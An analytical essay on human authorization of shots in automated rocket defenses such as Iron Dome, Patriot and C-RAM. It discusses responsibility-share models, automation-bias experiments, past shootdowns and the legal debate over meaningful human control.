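A higher share isn't necessarily better. Suppose the computer makes 10,000 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. One officer reverses exactly those ten, for a share of about 1%. Another reverses 200 at random, for a share of 14%, and ends up with about 210 wrong decisions, because nearly every reversal overturns a correct recommendation.

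Inattention can also raise the score. A crew that fails to approve 2% of proposed shots because nobody was looking scores the same 7% as a crew that refuses 2% for good reasons.

The measure is better at detecting reflexive approval. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that the US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons said an operator who only presses a button by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment". Such an operator would have a share near zero, but so would a careful officer whose computer is almost always right.

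The share also leaves out what people decided earlier. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prior control, which people exercise before a problem arises, from real-time control. When commanders redraw the defended areas or raise the firing threshold, they change the computer's recommendations, but the formula counts the effect as the machine's. In the imaginary 100-rocket attack, the choice of policy changed the number of hits by a factor of nine, while the crew's share was zero because they approved every proposed shot.

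### When it is best to agree

Suppose the computer's recommendations are right 99% of the time, and firing by mistake is as bad as holding fire by mistake. An officer who sees only the computer's display, and can't interpret the data better than the software does, should agree every time, which gives an error rate of 1%. Reversing 2% of the recommendations at random would raise the error rate to about 3%.

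A second source of information can change this, but only if it is very accurate. The table shows how likely the computer is to be wrong when an independent source contradicts it.

| Accuracy of the second source | Chance the computer is wrong when they disagree | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | Follow the computer |
| 99% | 50% | Either |
| 99.9% | 91% | Follow the source |

An officer who had the 99.9% accurate source for every decision and always followed it would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. The human share would be about 9%, which is still less than that of the officer who reversed 2% at random.

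A less reliable source can justify refusing to fire if firing by mistake is much worse than holding fire by mistake. Suppose a controller who is right 90% of the time warns that a helicopter is in the line of fire, but the computer shows clear airspace. Given this disagreement, the chance that the controller is right is only 1 in 12. The officer should still refuse if firing by mistake is more than 11 times as bad as holding fire by mistake, which it could easily be with ten people aboard the helicopter.

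Douer and Meyer work out a more general version using signal detection theory, a standard model of how well an observer tells targets from things that resemble them. Targets score higher on average than lookalikes on whatever the observer measures, but the two groups' scores overlap. The observer's *sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. With a cutoff halfway between the averages, an observer with a sensitivity of 1 classifies 69% of objects correctly, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 classifies 87%.

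In their example of an automated weapon, the human share falls below 20% when the computer's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero when it is three times the person's. They also assume that the person and the computer observe different, uncorrelated properties of the object, such as its appearance and its radar echo. An Iron Dome officer often lacks this advantage. A crew that has only its screen relies on the same radar as the computer, so its share could be even lower.

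The human share rises when the person and the computer's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. When the computer is three times as sensitive, a large enough disagreement raises the share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. An officer who strongly disliked wasting interceptors might overrule software that commanders had made very sensitive. Before the 2018 launches at machine-gun fire, though, the crews' orders and the software's settings both favored firing, so the officers had little reason to refuse.

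Authorization and veto give the same share in this example because the human has the final word in both. For a rocket crew, the main difference between them is what happens when an operator fails to answer before the decision window closes. Douer and Meyer's model doesn't cover this because it leaves out time.

### The operator at the dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) also tried their model on a real control room in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*. They studied an Israeli cheese factory where an alarm signals that a milk tank is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails and the alarm sounds for a tank that still contains milk, but 99.975% of alarms are correct.

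Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty 90% of the time, which is much less reliable than the alarm. After an alarm, even if the operator remembers the tank as full, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. On average, walking over to check the tank costs about 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing it without checking ruins about 11 shekels' worth of milk. The best policy is to act on every alarm without checking, so the operator's calculated share is zero.

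The researchers then asked five employees about an operator who had obeyed a false alarm and ruined 2,000 liters of milk. The control room operator thought the operator in the story had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor, the production worker and two managers assigned much more, in some cases all of it. Five people are too few to establish a general pattern.

The shift supervisor's reasoning was better than the calculated zero implies. In the story, a supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank usually lasts four hours. Anyone who knew this had much better information than an operator's memory ordinarily provides, and the operator could have called to ask. An average over all alarms doesn't show the rare occasion when a colleague has the answer, as Lieutenant Kisilov's technician might have had at Eilat. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying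 Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, have since developed measures for a single past event, which would suit an accident inquiry better.

### Calculated, measured and perceived shares

The calculated share assumes that people use a machine's advice as well as possible. Douer and Meyer (2019) tested this assumption in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* by giving 60 students in Tel Aviv a simulated factory inspection. The students saw rectangles of different lengths and had to reject those that seemed to come from a longer, "defective" group. A red or green square showed an automated aid's verdict. Each student judged 100 rectangles with a weak aid (right 69% of the time) and 100 with a good aid (right 87% of the time).

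Half the students had an easy version of the task, in which they could do as well alone as the good aid, and the rest had a hard version, in which they could only match the weak aid. Afterward, the students answered questions about how much they had contributed.

| Task and aid | Calculated share | Measured share | Own rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, weak aid | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
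| Hard task, good aid | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy task, weak aid | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, good aid | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The calculated and measured shares mostly agree, and the students' own ratings follow the same order as the measured shares. The large exception is the group with the hard task and the good aid, who relied on themselves almost four times as much as they should have. They would have made better decisions by obeying the aid every time, and Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability. If an Iron Dome officer made the same mistake, human authorization would strongly affect decisions, but the town would be less safe.

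### Automation bias

Most critics of human approval worry about the opposite mistake, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an airplane was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

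Participants changed their first answer 23% of the time. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it should have contradicted the participant's first answer. If people seldom changed an answer that the advice supported, they switched in nearly half of the cases where it disagreed with them. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a little more, and 16% for those with the most.

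Deferring to advice isn't always a bias, however, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take it. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants correctly identified only 2.65 of five airplanes on average, barely better than guessing.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, age and sex.

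Military training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues can't establish that. The cadets all attended an American academy and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They were also more responsive to evidence about the adviser, switching nearly twice as often when they read that it had been extensively tested.

The same study probably overstates how often people reject correct AI advice. It reports that both groups did so in about 45% of trials, which would mean that people ignore good advice much more often than they follow bad advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to count cadets who already had the right answer, and had nothing to change, as having rejected the advice.

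### Time pressure, displays and fatigue

People rely more on an automated system when they have less time to look. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

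The system's advice improved participants' accuracy at every time limit, and most when they had the least time to look, but on average they still did worse than the system alone. Wrong advice made their answers worse at all three time limits, though this result rests on few cases because each person saw only two wrong verdicts per time limit. An earlier version of the study with an easier set of faces showed a similar pattern, but the effects weren't statistically significant.

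Automated advice doesn't always improve accuracy. In an older experiment on baggage X-rays, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants were right 86.3% of the time with an automated aid and 88.3% without it. Accuracy also fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high time pressure, mostly because people missed more targets. A hurried crew with a mediocre computer could therefore do slightly worse than one with no recommendation.

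The display can also affect how well an operator uses the computer's advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants in a simulated military command task chose which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, with a computer whose recommendations were right 75% of the time. They used the advice more accurately when the display explained how the computer had reached it, but not when it showed the computer's confidence level. By analogy, an Iron Dome officer might benefit more from seeing why the software classified a track as a rocket than from seeing a 95% confidence rating beside it. But the explanation would take time to read, and the officer may have only five seconds when the launch is nearby.

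*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) has the participants who most resemble a military crew. It analyzes results from 36 active-duty US personnel whose jobs include searching sonar images for threats on the seabed. Over more than 24 hours awake, they did one session without help, while alert, and three with an imperfect aid that highlighted possible targets.

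Participants' detection accuracy with the aid held steady as they grew tired, but they became worse at judging when they were right and trusted the aid less. The experiment didn't test tired people without the aid, so it can't show how much the aid protected them from the effects of fatigue. For a crew on a long shift, the poorer self-judgment could be the bigger problem, because an officer has to recognize their own doubt before asking a colleague to check.

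### How closely the volunteers resemble a crew

People in the airplane and face experiments committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an Iron Dome officer sees the computer's red mark first and may never form a separate opinion. The officer's computer is also probably right far more often than the aids in those experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate. Both differences suggest a crew would accept a wrong recommendation more readily than the volunteers did.

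Training, experience and higher stakes may have the opposite effect. An officer has practiced on the same equipment, may know which kinds of false track it produces, and can sometimes ask a technician. The cadets' results are encouraging on this point, but the cadets were answering a survey for a little course credit, with no lives at stake.

The airplane experiments also couldn't measure how often people overlook something because a machine hasn't pointed it out, since participants either received advice after giving an answer or received no advice and no second chance. A rocket crew would make this kind of error if it failed to notice a rocket heading for a town because the software hadn't marked it in red.

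Israel could test its own crews directly. They already train on simulations built into their consoles, so instructors could insert false tracks and count how many the officers refuse. About 180 false tracks per group would usually be enough to distinguish crews that accept 8% of them from crews that accept 18%. If one track in a hundred were false, each group would need to process about 18,000 tracks. Instructors could shorten the test by making false tracks more common, but the crews would then probably become more suspicious than they are on a normal shift.

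## The argument that authorization is a formality

If an officer approves nearly everything the computer proposes, it is fair to ask whether the officer decides anything. Critics who think not rely on four premises:

1. The crew has too little time to deliberate about a shot.
2. The officer sees only what the machine shows.
3. Officers therefore nearly always agree with the machine.
4. An approval that never changes the outcome is not a decision.

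Those who call authorization a formality argue that a person authorizes the shot in name only, because officers nearly always approve it. But the rare exceptions might be the whole reason for having an officer. The important question is whether the officer would refuse if there were good reason to, and a high rate of approval can't settle that. An authorization is substantive if the person giving it has the information, time and power to refuse, and if a refusal would change what happens.

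### Where the argument comes from

Human Rights Watch set out most of these premises in *Losing Humanity* in 2012. It wrote that people's involvement in automatic defenses, if any, is limited to accepting or overriding the computer's plan "in a matter of seconds". It based the claim that operators agree with the computer on research into automation bias and on Peter W. Singer, who wrote that few operators are willing to challenge what they see as the machine's better judgment. It gave no figures for how often Iron Dome or C-RAM crews refuse a shot.

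Human Rights Watch called for further study of these systems but not for a ban. It classed them as automatic rather than fully autonomous and thought they seemed less dangerous to civilians than weapons that attack people. But its definition of a fully autonomous weapon includes one whose human supervisor has so limited a role that they are effectively out of the loop. Under that definition, a crew that authorizes fire only as a formality doesn't count as human control.

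Human Rights Watch took up the question of blame in *Mind the Gap* (2015), which again named Iron Dome, the Phalanx and C-RAM as precursors of fully autonomous weapons, according to Nextgov's *Who's responsible for the autonomous killer robots?* (2015). In a summary of its findings, Human Rights Watch (2015) warned that programmers, manufacturers and soldiers could all escape liability for unlawful deaths that such weapons cause. Requiring an officer to approve each shot means there is always someone to hold responsible, but if the approval is a formality, that officer takes the blame for choices that engineers and commanders made. Bode and Watts argue that this already happens, with operators at the bottom of the chain of command often answering for failures in how others designed and ran the system.

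Bode and Watts give the fullest version of the argument. They call human control of air defenses "meaningless" in two ways. In a single engagement, the system is too fast and complex for the operator to deliberate, and they describe the operator's role in specific targeting decisions as "essentially meaningless". Over several decades, successive upgrades have handed more tasks to the machine, so the phrase "human control" has come to mean less. Armies have grown used to this without public debate, and Bode and Watts worry that it has become an unspoken norm for the role people should have in using force.

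Their own standard requires operators to understand how the system selects targets, where it tends to fail, and the situation around them. Operators must also be able to scrutinize the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it, and to abort an attack.

### Too little time

Writers on autonomous weapons often treat the lack of time as decisive. Sauer's *Stopping Killer Robots* lists Iron Dome among defenses that can react when there is no time for a human decision. PBS's *5 weapons that don't need a human to pull the trigger* presents it as making up for the time people need to analyze data and decide. But VOA describes an operator who receives a warning and then gives the command to fire, which is closer to what the crews say.

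The premise that operators have too little time to deliberate fits nearby launches much better than distant ones, which can leave most of a minute. Bode and Watts point out that several close-in defenses have a response time of about six seconds, and ask whether anyone can deliberate that quickly. But that figure is the time the machine takes to detect and engage a target in automatic mode, while the operator's deadline depends on how far away the target is. Iron Dome also isn't among the systems they list.

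More time doesn't guarantee a better decision either. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Its captain decided to fire about four minutes after the plane appeared on radar. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 had about one minute. Even with a minute, a crew can approve a shot without thinking. Five seconds can be enough to apply a rule that someone thought through carefully months earlier.

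Bode and Watts claim that a required approval becomes a time-limited veto. This plausibly describes a crew's habits if approving is routine and only refusing needs a reason. But authorization and veto still differ when nobody acts. On October 7, 2023, gunmen were near Lieutenant N's battery. If they had overrun the cabin, a battery that needs authorization would have stopped launching interceptors, while one with only a veto could have continued.

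### Only what the machine shows

This premise is often true, but less so when the crew has a source of information besides the radar, such as an air traffic controller on the phone. Bode and Watts themselves recommend giving operators sources beyond the system's own output. They quote the maker of Crotale, a French air defense system, as saying that operators can tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone with the system's infrared camera but not by radar. C-RAM's gun also has an infrared camera, but its crews have only seconds to use it.

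People can also reach different conclusions from the same data. A second American ship near the *Vincennes*, the frigate *Sides*, received the same radar information over a data link. Its captain didn't fire at the airliner, because it "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". On the *Vincennes*, the computer correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending.

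The captain of the *Sides* could use judgment because an aircraft's behavior gives clues to what it is. It may follow a civilian route, for example, or turn away after a warning. A rocket on a ballistic arc gives almost no such clues, so an officer with no outside information can add little to the computer's assessment of it.

### Agreement and refusal

Neither Israel nor the US Army publishes how often crews refuse a proposed shot. The known false alarms and the experiments on automation bias suggest that crews usually agree. The crew that saved the F-15 in 2021 is an exception, but it vetoed the shot after launch rather than refusing to authorize it.

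A high rate of agreement might only mean that the computer is usually right. It is worrying if officers would agree even when the computer was wrong, which training can make more likely. British investigators found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Bode and Watts add that the Army had become so confident in the Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War that it cut operators' training and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision about the Tornado.

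Monitoring a machine is also hard for people to do well. Bode and Watts cite research showing that operators have too little to do in quiet periods, which makes them less vigilant, and too much to do when something goes wrong. A rocket defense crew can go from one to the other in seconds. After weeks without an attack, the officer may have to judge several tracks at once, with little recent practice at doubting any of them.

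### A power that is rarely used

Critics who say that an approval "never changes the outcome" may mean that it never has or that it never could, and approval is a formality only if it never could. Two officers could each approve 1,000 launches, even though one would have refused if a controller had phoned about a helicopter and the other would have ignored the call. If nobody phoned, their records would be identical, but only the first officer was deciding whether to fire.

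Sharma, in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*, recalls the best-known case of a refusal that mattered, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming missiles was a malfunction. One such refusal is enough to justify keeping a person in the post for decades, because a mistake could have started a nuclear war. A mistaken Iron Dome launch usually just wastes an interceptor, so the case for a rarely used power to refuse is much weaker and depends mainly on the few launches that could kill someone.

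Whether the officer's check saves lives overall depends partly on how often waiting for approval makes a shot too late. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the computer proposes 20,000 shots, two of which would each bring down an aircraft with two people aboard, and the officer catches one of these. The check saves two lives. If waiting also makes one shot in 1,000 too late, and each of those 20 rockets has a 5% chance of killing one person, the delay causes one death on average, so the check is worth having. If waiting made one shot in 200 too late, the delay would cause five deaths on average, more than the two the check prevents.

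The delay does the most harm when rockets come from nearby. A commander who had cleared the airspace of friendly aircraft could therefore reasonably allow automatic fire at rockets launched from the nearest sites and require approval for the rest.

The US military faced a similar tradeoff after the Patriot accidents of 2003, when it began requiring crews to get specific authorization from the air force before engaging. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has studied the Patriot for many years, said this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission. The rule gave people more control over each shot but greatly weakened the defense.

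### Control through settings and circumstances

A defender of these systems could accept all four premises and reply that people exercise control earlier, by deciding where a battery operates and what it may shoot at. This reply has support even from campaigners against fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) called for a treaty to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. A few months later, Docherty (2020) answered common questions about the proposal in a document also titled *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. She wrote that the treaty would probably not restrict Iron Dome or the Phalanx, because they work within tight limits in relatively controlled environments, they target munitions rather than people, and a person can override them.

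This is hard to reconcile with another part of the paper. Docherty writes that merely switching on a weapon isn't meaningful control, and that operators need "sufficient time for deliberation". An Iron Dome officer with five seconds hardly has that. The two positions are consistent only if strict limits on a weapon can make up for weak control at the moment of firing. Docherty leaves room for this by treating control as a combination of the operator's decisions, the weapon's design and the limits on its use. The Campaign's acceptance of Iron Dome also depends only on a power to override, so it would still apply if a battery switched to automatic mode.

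Bode and Watts answer that such limits can fail and can't replace a person's judgment when the weapon is used. Their best example is the Tornado. Patriot's software had criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Its designers had based these criteria on the many types worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado met them. The jet also gave no response to the Patriot's electronic check for friendly aircraft. The Iron Dome launches at machine-gun fire in 2018 were similar, since the air force had deliberately made the system more sensitive.

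These cases show convincingly that settings can fail. They are weaker evidence that the operator is the decisive safeguard, because each case had an operator who didn't prevent the mistake. Better training might have saved the Tornado, but so might better classification criteria, even with the same crew. Bode and Watts have a good case for improving both.

If an army had to meet all of Bode and Watts's conditions for every shot, it would have to let the rockets with the shortest flights land, because no amount of training would let an officer properly scrutinize a target in five seconds. Bode and Watts recommend more scrutiny and new international law, but they don't call for armies to withdraw their existing air defenses. They leave unresolved the conflict between meeting their conditions and intercepting these rockets.

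### How far the airliner cases apply to rockets

Bode and Watts include both Iron Dome and the Phalanx in their catalog, but the cases they examine in detail involve other air defenses. These cases are the shootdowns of three airliners and of two jets that Patriot crews hit in 2003. One of the airliners was Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. The table shows three cases where they describe what the crew thought it was shooting at.

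| Aircraft | Defense system | What the crew took it for | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis | An Iranian fighter jet | The crew misread the plane's altitude and treated its silence as hostile |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Patriot | An anti-radiation missile | The classification criteria were too broad, and the friend-or-foe check got no response |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Tor | A cruise missile, by Iran's account | The crew couldn't reach its superiors and had about ten seconds |

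In each case, people died because a crew misidentified an aircraft. A rocket-defense crew can misidentify things too, but the mistake is usually much less serious because most false rocket tracks come from objects with nobody aboard, such as bullets. The findings about over-trust and boredom apply more directly to rocket defense because they concern how people supervise machines, whatever the target is.

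The aircraft cases are relevant to rocket defense for two reasons. First, the Tornado's flight path fit a missile's profile closely enough that the software misclassified it, and a rocket defense system could make the same kind of error. By one account, an Iron Dome battery mistook the F-15 for a rocket in 2021. Second, Iron Dome now also engages drones, whose paths can resemble those of small aircraft. The airliner cases become more relevant as drones make up more of its targets.

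### What governments say

Israeli crews insist that a person makes the final decision, but Israel takes a less strict position in the international debate on autonomous weapons. Israel holds that people can keep such a weapon lawful by limiting its targets, its tasks, and where and for how long it operates. They can also program it to wait for human input when the legality of an action is unclear. Authorization is therefore one safeguard among several, and the air force could drop it without contradicting the government's position.

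The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Docherty objects that judgment is only a way of thinking, while control includes the power to act on it. An officer may judge that something is wrong but lack the control to stop the shot. An officer with a working abort button but no idea when to press it has control but little judgment.

US law has stricter wording for defenses against ballistic missiles. According to Bode and Watts, a 1987 requirement allows lethal fire only after an "affirmative human decision", but nobody has defined the term. Hawley thinks the law has had little effect because armies can satisfy it with little more than a "warm body" at the control station. If so, the law allows the formality that critics complain about. The requirement concerns ballistic missiles, so it doesn't settle what a C-RAM crew must do about a mortar bomb.

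The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons hasn't settled the matter either. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty as of May 2025, and the group was preparing possible elements of an agreement for a conference in 2026. The group's more recent wording is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under that wording, a five-second approval could be enough to intercept a rocket but far too little to attack a person, which seems sensible. But the wording also lets each government decide what the context requires.

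### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" with "command". They think "control" suggests micromanaging a machine, which becomes less practical as the machine does more of the work. Their model is mission command, which many Western armies use. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the desired result and how much risk is acceptable, then trusts subordinates to work out the details.

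Mission command describes part of what happens with Iron Dome. Air force commanders choose what to defend and how many interceptors to use, and the battery applies those choices to each rocket. But mission command depends on subordinates who understand the commander's purpose well enough to change the plan when circumstances change. A battle management computer applies its thresholds even when the commander would no longer want it to. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and answer "yes and no" to whether machines can satisfy several of the principles of mission command.

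Mission command suggests that the officer in a battery, as the subordinate who can use initiative, should catch the cases that the commander's rules didn't anticipate. That still requires time and information that the computer lacks, so the critics' first two premises are just as important under the new name. There is also a risk that a military will claim its weapons are under human command when nobody is checking individual shots.

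### Treating Iron Dome as civil defense

Richemond-Barak and Feinberg accept that Iron Dome is autonomous and argue that the law of war should encourage it anyway. In their view it isn't a weapon, because it only destroys incoming projectiles and can't be used to attack anyone. They compare it to body armor, bunkers, and a baseball player who raises a bat to block a ball thrown at his head. They would classify it as civil defense and exclude it from any rules on autonomous weapons, which would make human authorization much less important legally.

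They also argue that interceptions protect Palestinians, because Israel feels less pressure to attack launch sites when fewer rockets get through. The evidence is mixed. By their figures, there were 376 Palestinian civilian casualties in the Gaza fighting of 2008–2009, before Iron Dome, and 1,283 in 2014. They point out that the 2014 war lasted longer and that casualties per day and per rocket fell, but they admit that nobody can fully separate Iron Dome's effect from other changes between the two wars.

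Their 2016 claim that Iron Dome isn't a weapon has become harder to defend. They distinguish it from ordinary air defenses partly on the grounds that those can kill people in aircraft. Since 2016, one Iron Dome interceptor has nearly destroyed an F-15 and another has killed a sailor on an Israeli patrol boat. They also report that Iron Dome personnel told them interceptors that miss go to a preset location, but evidently that doesn't always happen. Iron Dome's purely defensive purpose makes firing easier to justify, but its interceptors can still harm other people nearby.

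### When the target is only a rocket

Docherty wants humans to control the use of force for several reasons. A machine that selects people as targets violates their dignity by reducing them to data, and it can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage as the law requires. It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for what the machine does. The concern about dignity doesn't apply to destroying a rocket, since no person is the target. Weighing the harm is usually easy if the rocket is heading for an apartment block and nobody is near the interceptor's path.

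In that situation, it probably doesn't matter morally whether the officer's approval is a formality. Insisting that the officer really deliberate could even be wrong if people in the building died in the meantime.

A rushed decision is also easier to excuse in rocket defense than in an attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military can't choose a very fast method of attack and then use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. The briefing is about AI that helps people select targets and explicitly leaves out autonomous weapons, but the principle helps explain the difference. In rocket defense, the attacker sets the deadline, and the defender can gain a few seconds with better radar but can't put the decision off for long.

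### Aircraft, debris and people on open ground

The officer's approval matters most when the computer may have missed or misidentified an aircraft in the way. A check that exists only on paper may be worse than no check, because pilots and air traffic controllers might take risks they would avoid if they knew nobody was looking. If a military can't give crews enough time and information to check the airspace, it should keep its aircraft farther from the weapons.

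A false or misplaced track could also endanger people near the supposed launch point, because C-RAM passes that location to friendly artillery. Firing back is a separate and much more serious decision, because it can kill people who had nothing to do with the attack. There is usually also more time to make that decision. Approval to fire the gun at a mortar bomb should never count as approval to fire at the place the bomb seemed to come from.

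Falling debris is a different problem because it can hurt people even when the crew makes no mistake. Suppose a rocket that lands in a town has a 5% chance of killing someone, and the debris from an interception has a 0.1% chance. If every interception works, firing makes people safer only when the rocket has more than a 2% chance of landing in the town. Commanders are mostly responsible for the risk from debris, because they can account for such small probabilities when they set the selection threshold, while an officer can't estimate them in a few seconds.

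Authorization gives the least protection to people who live in the open areas where the battery lets rockets fall. The computer doesn't recommend an interception there, so the officer has nothing to approve. In July 2014 a rocket killed a man in a Bedouin community in Israel's Negev desert. Israeli rights groups said at the time that the military treated many Bedouin villages, which the state doesn't officially recognize, as open areas.

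These residents have limited legal protection. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg point out that the law of war mostly governs how armies treat the other side and has few rules about protecting a country's own people. One exception is Article 58 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to protect their civilians from the effects of attacks, but Israel hasn't joined that treaty.
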